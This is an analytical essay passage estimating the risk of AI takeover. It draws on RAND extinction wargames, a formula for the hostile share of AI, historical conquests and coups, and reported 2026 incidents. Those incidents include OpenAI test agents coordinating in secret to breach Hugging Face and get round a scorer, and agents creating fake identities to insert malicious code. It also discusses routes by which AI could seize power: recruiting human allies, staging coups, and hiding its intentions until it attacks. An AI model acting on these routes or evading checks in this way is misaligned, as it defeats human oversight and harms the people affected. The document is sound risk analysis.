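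RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out extinction from a pandemic, but could not determine whether it was likely. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that deliberate heating of the climate is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They were unsure how AI would help bring this about.

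In all three scenarios, killing everyone would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave about 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An attacker would have to keep going after society had collapsed and find the survivors. The team concluded that AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

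- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems involved;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing until it succeeded;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The last requirement is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficiency. Based on Denain and Rivière's figures, AI agents will probably not meet it before the 2030s unless they can manage with a very small part of today's infrastructure. The Sociable reports that the RAND team expected the infrastructure AI now relies on to shut down if enough people died. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

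The method is better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but three people failing to find one is fairly weak evidence for it, and these three came close. The team gave no probability because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers, so "immensely difficult" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

They also concluded that extinction would not be plausible in these scenarios unless somebody intended it. That is reasonable for the disasters they studied, but humans have unintentionally driven many species to extinction by taking their habitat. A fully automated economy that kept expanding could do the same to humans.

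### The reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that a conqueror doesn't need to kill everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. The group argues that once AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

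The Observatory is right that RAND studied causing human extinction, a much harder task than takeover. Vermeer uses the study to argue against shutting down AI development, saying that people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That conclusion also depends on the risk of takeover, which the study doesn't assess.

The Dutch example is much weaker than the group suggests, because the number of deaths doesn't measure the attacker's power. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded, could bomb more cities and had soldiers to occupy the country. Deaths in the same proportion today would total about a million worldwide. Covid-19 killed several times as many people without any government giving up power. To force a surrender, AI agents would need a believable threat to do worse and some way of making people obey afterwards.

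The Observatory suggests that AI agents could manipulate what people believe through the media, or steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to hire whomever they needed. Both are possible, but neither is a plan for ruling the world, and one reader complained that the Observatory's reply had no concrete example. The Observatory also objects that RAND tried to guess how a far more intelligent mind would act. That is a good reason not to treat RAND's three scenarios as a complete list, but the objection applies equally to anyone confident that such a mind would succeed.

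In the comments, the reply's author adds that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as has happened in many genocides. But the killers in those genocides expected to live. People would be much less likely to obey if they realised that they would be killed too, so an AI would have to deceive them until the end or have robots ready to kill those who remained.

### Killing everyone and taking control

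Extinction and takeover therefore have different thresholds. AI agents would have to reach every survivor to kill everyone, but to take control they would only have to defeat or win over enough of the people and institutions that could stop them. Many conquerors have done this with the help of local allies. RAND's findings are good evidence that the threshold for extinction is very high, but they have little bearing on the threshold for takeover.

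Exterminating people would be self-defeating for AI agents that need human labour, but this need wouldn't prevent a takeover in which people keep working. Most people might do the same jobs as before, for the same companies, while AI agents made the important decisions. The agents would need few robots, because people would do the physical work and guard one another.

Such a takeover would be easier to carry out than extermination but also easier to reverse. Engineers would still operate the power stations and could shut them down if they acted together. A shutdown would seriously harm people by cutting power to hospitals and water pumps, and AI agents could punish or replace the first few engineers who tried. In the earlier example, the agents would have to prevent a general revolt for two years while factories built 20 million robots, or for 40 years if production never rose above the present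 limit on reducers.

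## How much of the world's AI would act against humans

The remaining factor in the formula N × A × h × e is the hostile share, h. It is the product of three fractions:

h = f₁ × f₂ × f₃

Here f₁ is the fraction of running AI that is misaligned, f₂ is the fraction of misaligned AI that would act on its goals despite human resistance, and f₃ is the fraction of that active AI that works together. An agent that wants control but keeps behaving well because it expects to lose counts toward f₁ but not f₂. An agent that attacks alone counts toward f₂ but not f₃, although it may still do damage.

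### Dividing seven million workers

The fractions in the following illustration are invented. Suppose 7 million digital workers are running and 2 million people are in a position to resist. The 7 million figure is Epoch AI's estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI's hardware could support in 2025. Each AI worker counts as much as one person, whichever side it is on.

| | High share | Low share |
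|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 90% | 30% |
| Fraction of misaligned AI that would act | 80% | 20% |
| Fraction of active AI that acts together | 75% | 10% |
| Hostile share | 54% | 0.6% |
| Hostile workers | 3.78 million | 42,000 |
| Aligned workers | 700,000 | 4.9 million |
| Power ratio if no AI helps humans | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| Power ratio if aligned AI helps humans | 1.4 | 0.006 |
| Power ratio if all other AI helps humans | 0.7 | 0.005 |

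The hostile share is 90 times as large in the first column as in the second, but if aligned AI helps humans, the power ratio is about 230 times as large. The ratio differs by more because each AI worker the attackers lose is one the defenders gain.

The bottom row is too optimistic in the first column, because most of the 3.2 million workers outside the attack are also misaligned. An agent that stays out of an attack because it might fail has little reason to help stop it.

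As the AI workforce grows, the number of human defenders matters less, and whether the other AI defends humans matters more. With 7 million AI workers, the attackers need 64 percent of them to match everyone else if all the other AI helps humans, and 29 percent if it does nothing. With 233 million, the number that all the world's AI chips could have run at the end of 2025, they need just over 50 percent if the other AI helps humans and less than 1 percent if it does nothing.

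### Many copies of a few models

If training accidentally gives a model a bad goal, every copy of that model starts out with it. A human army might have one traitor in every thousand soldiers, but an army of copies could be all loyal or all disloyal. Copies do behave differently when given different instructions and tasks, so the bad goal may affect the behavior of only some of them.

The average hostile share can mislead because the danger also depends on whether AI workers turn hostile together. Suppose that 10 percent of the 7 million workers are certain to be hostile and the rest help humans. The power ratio is then 0.08, and the contest success function gives the attackers a 0.7 percent chance of winning if m is 2. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all 7 million are hostile and a 90 percent chance that none are. The average share is the same, but the attackers' overall chance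 of winning is about 9 percent. If m is 1, the two cases are equally dangerous, so shared flaws are worse than scattered ones only when the stronger side wins fairly reliably.

Shared flaws would matter more if the AI industry became more concentrated. Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic might use 80 percent of the world's AI compute within five years if they keep growing much faster than everyone else. A flaw in both companies' models could then affect most of the AI in the world.

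In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky thinks competition will not prevent this kind of disaster if AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. For example, two countries with equal numbers of AI workers would have no balance of power if both workforces were on the same side. Many people expect competition to prevent disaster because lots of companies and governments will have AI and none will be able to overpower the others. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new technology.

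That is true, but Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would be willing to coordinate and does not try to show it. In the illustration, he in effect sets all three fractions close to 100 percent. His argument is useful for showing that having many competing owners doesn't by itself protect people, but it gives little reason to expect the AI systems to join forces.

Karnofsky also explains why a low hostile share might not stay low. He compares misaligned AI systems to a population that is ready to revolt but mostly avoids hopeless attacks on its government until it sees a chance to band together. People in civil wars can start fighting suddenly. If AI agents behaved the same way, f₂ could be almost zero for years and then jump, and a survey of their behaviour just before the jump would show nothing wrong.

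AI Impacts also warns that even if developers learn to give AI systems good goals, competition could favor unsafe systems. Developers can still choose different goals, and the systems that sell best or spread fastest will make up more of the population. Safe systems may not be the cheapest or the most profitable, so f₁ could rise over time without anybody wanting it to.

### Different makers and different goals

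Having many developers also makes it harder for misaligned systems to agree. Suppose one misaligned AI agent wants to increase a company's revenue forever, and another wants the same for that company's main competitor. Each would lose almost everything if the other took control. They might still fight humans together and divide the world afterwards, particularly if they could check each other's promises by inspecting each other's code. Without such checks, each would risk the other turning on it after they won.

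Each group of AI agents could also tell people about the plan, which might earn it more trust and more computers and weaken a rival. If a conspiracy needed five groups, and each had a 30 percent chance (an invented figure) of revealing the plan, the chance of it staying secret would be 17 percent. Copies of a single model would be less likely to betray one another for such gains, since they may all have the same goals.

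A misaligned system may also not seek to take over. AI Impacts points out that agents, like horses, can have goals without pursuing them with total dedication, and that a horse is plausibly worth more to its owner than an animal that zealously optimised for something. Customers might likewise prefer AI agents that finish a job and stop. AI Impacts also notes that people's goals vary widely, and that an even wider range of goals is compatible with behaving well under the right incentives. A system with somewhat bad goals might then count towards f₁ but never towards f₂.

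Corporations pursue goals that can conflict with the public's and command far more labour than any individual, but they have not combined to overthrow everyone else. AI Impacts therefore asks anyone who accepts the argument for existential risk from AI to explain why corporations are not an existential risk too. One possible answer is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents and vote for governments that regulate their employers. Replacing those people with AI might remove that protection, so the history of corporations offers only limited reassurance about AI.

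### Humans with the best AI

Humans resisting AI agents would have the best available tools, and AI Impacts points out that these include AI systems that are not agents. A program that searches software for flaws or flags suspicious payments can be extremely useful without having goals of its own, so it has no reason to join an attack.

Such tools reduce A and add to the defenders' numbers. If an AI agent is five times as good as an unaided person at finding security flaws, and a tool makes people three times as good, the agent's advantage falls to 5/3, or about 1.7. AI Impacts concludes that nobody knows whether AI agents would have a large advantage at the relevant tasks once people have such tools.

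However, AI without goals doesn't automatically give humans an advantage. Attackers can use a flaw-finding program too, and they need only one flaw that the defenders have not fixed. People may also hand over so many decisions that they can no longer tell whether their AI systems are helping. AI Impacts quotes Cotra's description of a future in which AI advisers effectively run businesses, governments and armies while humans rubber-stamp the results. If the advisers were misaligned, they could lie, divert resources and cover their tracks, even though the humans would nominally have the best AI in the world.

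### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and had meant to isolate them from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs an attack by AI agents. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through shared software, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies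 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the attackers were 3.5 percent of the total. Most of the agents never used the message board, and the attackers were 58 percent of those that did. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. About 500 agents used the board but never joined the attack, though some of them had already stopped running when it began.

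The agents on the board were not a random sample, though. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, which gave them a reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks might have been less willing to join.

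The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, divided the work into projects and sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others set up mailboxes, rules for vetoing risky actions and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. The veto rules often worked but sometimes failed. One agent, for example, announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

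Some agents also gave up their own chances of success to help the group. The organisers asked agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks, and pressured those that hesitated. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. They think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached.

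Nobody had told the agents to cooperate in this test, but they had probably learned to do so earlier. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this taught them to look for other agents even when the tool was unavailable. In some training runs, agents earned rewards for improvising a way to share information. According to Scientific American, after OpenAI deleted a message board its agents had made, they created a new one by a different method. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the old board, so no agent needed to remember that board to create another.

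For f₃, the incident is strong evidence that copies of one model can coordinate on a large scale without anybody planning it, and some evidence that different models from one company can too. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software, so agents can help later agents they never interact with.

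### What the agents wanted

The attackers wanted to pass a test. They had quickly worked out how to produce passing answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping the group. An AI system classified the agents, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the results in detail.

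Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI had never switched on, because they had all drawn the same wrong conclusion from a research paper. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Copies that share goals and methods can also share mistakes, which makes a large hostile group less powerful than you would expect from its size.

Hugging Face's staff came to a similar view of the motive. Adrien Carreira, a staff member, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents were misaligned in the sense that they knowingly did what OpenAI did not want, but Wijk and colleagues found no plan to take control from humans. OpenAI and the investigators agree that the agents tried hard to deceive automated checks but showed little sign of trying to hide from people.

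This is reassuring about the agents' goals but much less so about their restraint. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person because it considered the message manipulative. But such objections rarely made much difference. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. Some of those agents thought they had no way to report what they had seen, so a simple reporting channel might have changed the result.

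These events support Karnofsky's doubts about warning signs. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were already using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the July attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

The incident is weaker evidence of how AI systems behave in ordinary use. In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the software and instructions that customers receive. If that result is correct, f₂ depends heavily on how people set the agents up. However, the result comes from preliminary experiments by a company with an interest in the answer. It also concerns agents that were too eager to finish a task, and such agents may respond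 to clearer instructions much better than agents that seek power.

### Models from different companies

All the agents in the July attack belonged to OpenAI, so it provides no evidence that rival companies' models would work together. Another incident that month involved several companies' models, but the agents mostly differed in whether they misbehaved at all. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had open access to the internet and some safety filters were switched off. Information Security Buzz reports that AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

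According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took none. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several fake identities to persuade one of the people who ran it. Because one agent controlled all the identities, this was deception rather than cooperation between AI systems.

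The results suggest that misbehaviour varies from model to model, although 122 runs are too few to show that the five other models would never do the same. They also show that models from two competing companies can misbehave in similar ways without any contact. Developers use similar training methods, so a large part of the world's AI could share a flaw even if no single company dominated. The flawed systems would still have to find one another and agree on a goal before they counted as one hostile group.

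Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of a closed environment, whereas Meta gave a model internet access by mistake and the model then broke into another company's system. Several incidents in one year are therefore not evidence of a growing alliance between AI systems.

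### AI on the defenders' side

Humans worked with AI to investigate the July attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI's offices to study more than a thousand records, most of them extremely long. They used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and say they could not have done the work in that time without it.

But the investigators had to trust a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described an attacker's dishonest code submission without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have caught it. AI made the defenders much faster but somewhat less reliable, so they could not count each AI helper as a full ally.

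People who don't know which AI systems to trust could switch off every system they can reach. Suppose they did this in the illustration, after a tenth of the hostile workers had copied themselves to computers that nobody could find. With a high hostile share, the power ratio would fall from 1.4 to 0.19, because humans would lose 700,000 helpers but stop 3.4 million attackers. With a low share, it would fall from 0.006 to 0.002, and humans would lose 4.9 million useful workers to stop about 38,000 hostile ones. Switching everything off makes most sense when the hostile share is high, but a high share would look low if hostile agents behaved well until they attacked.

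## What history suggests about small groups gaining control

Small groups have sometimes defeated much more powerful opponents, though a side with a tenth of its opponents' power usually loses. Between 1519 and 1533, a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. A few years earlier, a Portuguese commander with about a thousand soldiers had begun seizing some of the richest ports in Asia. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses these conquests as counterexamples to the claim that an actor must be more powerful than the rest of the world to take it over. Kokotajlo is not a historian and worked mainly from Wikipedia, but says three long history books later confirmed his account.

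### Three conquests

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, larger still | Port cities and empires around the Indian Ocean |
| Dates | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 (completed by others) | 1506–1513 |
| Own force | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | 168 soldiers | Usually about 1,000 soldiers |
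| Aim | Rule the empire | Rule the empire | Hold the ports and control trade |

Cortés destroyed his ships after landing so that his men could not retreat. On the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received Cortés, who took him hostage in his own palace and gave orders through him. The expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés, who defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army.

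In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. Cortés took refuge in the city of Tlaxcala and organised a general uprising. When he attacked the capital again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

By the final battle, the two sides were of similar size. Cortés had between 0.3 and 2.5 times as many fighters as the Aztecs. His army had grown at least 160-fold in 25 months, doubling about every three months. The conquest shows that an actor can start with almost nothing and gain control, but not that it can win the decisive battle without first growing much larger.

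Recruiting the enemy's subjects raises the power ratio quickly because each recruit strengthens one side and weakens the other. If an actor with negligible power of its own wins over a fraction s of its opponents' strength, the power ratio becomes s / (1 − s). Winning over a tenth gives a ratio of 0.11, and half gives a ratio of 1. AI agents could gain power this way without building data centres.

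Pizarro arrived in the middle of a plague and a civil war. The Inca emperor, who had just defeated his brother, let the Spaniards approach because they claimed to come in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, took him hostage, ruled through him for months and then killed him. With the help of some Inca generals, the Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, and installed puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the city. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, so the conquest took much longer than the capture of the emperor.

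Afonso planned to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut out other traders. He helped draw up the plan only eight years after Europeans first sailed there around Africa. His opponents usually outnumbered him and sometimes had more cannons. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed the plan by 1513, which is too generous. Afonso failed that year to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and merchants kept shipping spices through the Red Sea.

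### The argument from a small advantage

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. It can do so even if it knows little about its opponents and its members are fighting one another.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the results. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' other advantage was experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent about a century capturing ports around Africa. The Aztec and Inca emperors had never dealt with such invaders and misjudged what they would dare to do.

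If he is right, better software for flying drones, intercepting missiles, breaking into networks and writing propaganda might be enough for AI agents to gain control, and they would not need fantastic new weapons. He also suggests imagining a conflict in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

Experience is a less obvious advantage for AI agents than it was for the Spaniards. AI agents could read about every recorded conquest, but neither they nor the humans resisting them would have been through an AI takeover before. Smaller incidents would also teach people what to expect. For example, when American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers already knew that Western navies had defeated China. They had to sign unfavourable treaties, but Japan stayed independent and modernised its army.

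### Disease

Matthew Barnett and others argued in reply to the essay that disease did much more than cunning to destroy the American empires. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war. Estimates of the share of Incas who died before or during Pizarro's campaign range from about half to 90 percent, and the epidemic may have started the civil war that he exploited.

Even if disease removed 90 percent of the Aztecs' strength and none of the Spaniards', Cortés's men would still have faced odds of about a hundred to one, because he landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. But a society that loses nine tenths of its people may lose much more than nine tenths of its power, because its commanders are dead, its fields are untended and nobody knows whom to obey.

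Smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and found allies, and it killed people on both sides. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, yet no group of a few hundred foreigners took over a kingdom there. Disease therefore seems to have helped the conquistadors greatly without being sufficient on its own. It played no part in Afonso's success, but he captured ports rather than empires, as one would expect if disease made the difference in the Americas.

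Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he dropped that qualification after reading more. He probably should have kept it for the two American cases.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to the smallpox that aided the Spanish conquests in the Americas is an engineered pandemic. It would harm people but not software, much as smallpox spared most Spaniards because they had survived it as children. But it would also kill the workers who keep the agents' computers running. AI agents might do better to wait for a war, a financial crisis or a natural epidemic, since nobody has to plan these.

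### Allies, ships and reinforcements

Based on the figures for the final battle, local people made up about 99 percent of Cortés's army. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall describes seeking such allies as a standard procedure of Spanish conquest. He thinks Manco would probably have destroyed the Spaniards at Cuzco in 1536 if they had lacked Andean allies, whose numbers grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000 during the siege.

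The Tlaxcalans and others were fighting their own war against an old enemy and saw the Spaniards as useful newcomers, so it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered Mexico. The Spaniards later treated Tlaxcala better than its neighbours, but they broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

Rival governments could make the same mistake with AI agents, each giving its AI systems more authority over weapons and intelligence because it fears the other government more than the AI. Most Tlaxcalans at least knew they were fighting beside foreigners, whereas a government might believe it was only using a tool.

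The Spaniards' technological advantage was probably more than modest, since their opponents had no horses, guns or iron weapons. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was almost as good. But small groups of horsemen repeatedly routed much larger armies that had never fought cavalry. Afonso's advantage on land was smaller, though his ships let him choose where to attack and leave when a battle went badly.

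Ships also connected the conquerors to a base that nobody in America could reach. This is the biggest difference between the conquerors and AI agents, whose base is data centres in their opponents' territory. Agents that had secretly copied themselves to other computers would be in a better position, but they would still depend on power stations run by humans.

Spain and Portugal sent reinforcements, but only a tiny fraction of either country took part in the conquests. Cortés gained many of his soldiers from a force sent to arrest him. Something similar could happen if a company used one group of AI agents to police another and the two joined forces. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also recruited other agents, although those had not been sent to stop them.

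The conquistadors won despite quarrelling among themselves, and Kokotajlo expects that AI agents could likewise take over while competing fiercely with each other. This is plausible only if the agents' opponents fail to exploit the divisions. Modern governments have intelligence services and would have some AI systems of their own, so they might find it easier than the Incas did to set one group of attackers against another.

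### The expeditions that failed

Three famous victories are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo responds to the concern about cherry-picking by noting that all three conquerors came from the same small region at the same time, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. He had not heard of Afonso when he began the essay, but he predicted that a third case would exist, looked for one and found Afonso.

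That is a weak test because a search for successful conquerors misses the unsuccessful ones. When asked about failures after the 2020 talk, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If Cortés and Pizarro are the only successes, the success rate is between 14 and 25 percent. But most of those parties never found an empire to attack, so their failures are poor evidence of how an attack would have gone.

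Other Spaniards met resistance and lost. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. In Chile, the Mapuche people killed the conquistador Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and kept most of their land until the nineteenth century. They had no emperor for the Spanish to kidnap. Dividing authority among many governments and companies may similarly protect people today, if those institutions do not all rely on the same AI systems.

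### Coups and expectations

In the same talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror, much like a coup leader, can succeed by becoming a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

Suppose that an army officer gains 1 unit by joining a successful coup, loses 3 by joining a failed one, and gains or loses nothing by staying neutral. If p is the officer's estimate of the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when

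p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3

which means that p must be above 75 percent. If every officer thinks the chance is 60 percent, nobody joins and the coup fails. If the plotters seize the television station, announce that the president has fled and raise everyone's estimate to 80 percent, everyone joins and the coup succeeds. The officers do not have to like the president any less than before.

The standard dataset on coups (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. In about half of them, the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days. A small group can therefore take over a state far more often than the number of soldiers on each side would predict.

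This rate covers open attempts by soldiers and other members of the state elite, so it does not apply to everyone who would like to seize power. The dataset also leaves out plots that the police discovered or the plotters abandoned. If three plots ended early for each one that became an open attempt, about one plot in eight would succeed. Plotters also tend to act when their chances look good, and many already command troops.

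AI agents would have some advantages in a coup. They could fake orders and broadcasts, talk to thousands of officers at once, and learn from the officers' messages which ones were wavering. If they already controlled an army's drones, they would need to persuade fewer officers. But an officer who expects colleagues to accept a general as ruler may not expect them to accept a computer program. The agents might need a human to act as the apparent leader, and that person could betray them.

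A coup also captures only one state. If attempts in ten countries each had an even chance of success, and the results were independent, AI agents would have about one chance in a thousand of taking all ten. A shared communications system or a common AI model could make success in several countries much more likely, while news of the first coup could alert other governments.

### Companies as a test of the argument

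The corporations objection to the argument for existential risk from AI is that companies have not already taken over. Grace develops it by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Almost every step still applies, so the argument implies that companies are about to take control of the future from humans.

Grace agrees that companies cause real problems, but few people think they will end civilisation. She considers three explanations: companies consist of humans who can restrain them, they are not intelligent enough, or they do not pursue their goals coherently enough. If any of these is correct, the argument about AI would have to include the premise that AI systems lack the same limitation, and show that it is true.

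Employees think at human speed, and adding more of them does not produce one superhuman mind. They can also refuse to cooperate, which is the most convincing explanation for why companies have not gained control. A company that replaced its employees with AI might no longer face that restraint.

However, the East India Company shows that a group can employ humans and still succeed at conquest. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 company soldiers, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal's army of about 50,000. Clive had secretly made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept his troops out of the fighting. The company made Mir Jafar the new ruler. By 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it later ruled much of India.

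Clive, a human employee of the company, had good reason to help it because he made £234,000 from the victory. Letters between India and London took months, so directors could not approve each decision before their agents acted. Humans inside an organisation may protect the people they identify with and do little for those outside it. The company's shareholders in London, for example, did not have to live under its rule.

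The company also threatened Indian independence rather than human survival, since it needed people to farm the land and pay taxes. Its own Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over its territory the following year. The company's dependence on human labour did therefore check its power, but only after a century, and the rebellion did not restore Indian rule.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that companies are the wrong comparison because governments are the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on many people. But no government has ruled everyone or lasted forever. According to the essay, this record does not clearly support either side.

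It also suggests that companies may look harmless because governments stop them from becoming dangerous. A government would not let a company keep its own nuclear weapons. If that is why companies have not taken over, their good record offers little reassurance about AI systems that become more powerful than the governments supervising them.

### Humans and other species

Carlsmith and many others compare humans with chimpanzees. The comparison is good evidence that a difference in mental ability can eventually produce an enormous difference in power, but much weaker evidence that ability alone is enough to do so.

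Grace points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. Her example of a Stone Age genius illustrates that humans owe most of their power to inherited culture, meaning discoveries that people shared and accumulated over generations. People with brains about as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or built a city.

The human population grew along with human culture. There were probably a few million people when farming began and there are now about eight billion, while only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees remain in the wild. More people make more discoveries, which help feed more people. Comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot separate the effects of ability, numbers and culture, because humans gained all three.

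Unlike early humans, AI agents can learn from what people have already written, and copies of one model can share what they learn. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at both absorbing knowledge and coordinating, although she notes that some knowledge exists only in habits, workplaces and machines. If she is right, AI agents could gain power much faster than early humans did.

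But humans can use the same knowledge as AI agents, including discoveries that AI systems make and sell. A chimpanzee cannot buy a rifle or read a book about human weaknesses. The comparison with chimpanzees becomes more worrying if AI agents keep their discoveries to themselves, or if their work becomes too complicated for people to understand.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries to quantify the species comparison. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans reached their habitats. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and the other seven have apparently caused no such extinctions, so the average per great ape species is 50 / 8, or about 6 percent. Across roughly 450 primate species, the average is 0.1 percent.

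The estimate therefore changes by a factor of 450 depending on whether monkeys count as newly intelligent species. The figure that counts only humans seems more relevant to AI agents that inherit human culture, since culture is the clearest difference between humans and other primates. But a single case cannot show how often newly intelligent species do such damage.

### Reading a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. Good forecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the case at hand. Freitas-Groff applies this method to superhuman AI, using reference classes drawn from new species, governments and companies, past inventions, known extinction risks, current AI systems and defective products.

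| Reference class | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open coup attempts, 1950–2010 | Plotters take a state and hold it for a week | About 50% |
| Spanish expeditions in the Americas, by Kokotajlo's rough count | Expedition conquers an empire | 14–25% |
| Arrival of humans | Large animal species that die out | 50% |
| The same, averaged over the great apes | Large animal species that die out | 6% |
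| The same, averaged over all primates | Large animal species that die out | 0.1% |
| Threatening inventions | Invention causes human extinction | 0.6–6% |

No invention has caused human extinction, so the last row is not a simple frequency. Freitas-Groff uses a standard method for estimating the rate of something that has never happened. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

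0.5 / (n + 1)

With seven inventions, this gives 6.25 percent, and with 80 it gives about 0.6 percent. Counting nuclear weapons as one invention therefore gives a higher estimate than counting each type of bomb separately, even though the history is the same. The absence of any past human extinction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record one.

Freitas-Groff combines the classes in various ways and puts the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The choice of average greatly affects the estimate. For the extinctions that new species cause over a comparable period, the ordinary average is 6.7 percent, but the geometric mean, which gives small estimates more influence, is 0.5 percent.

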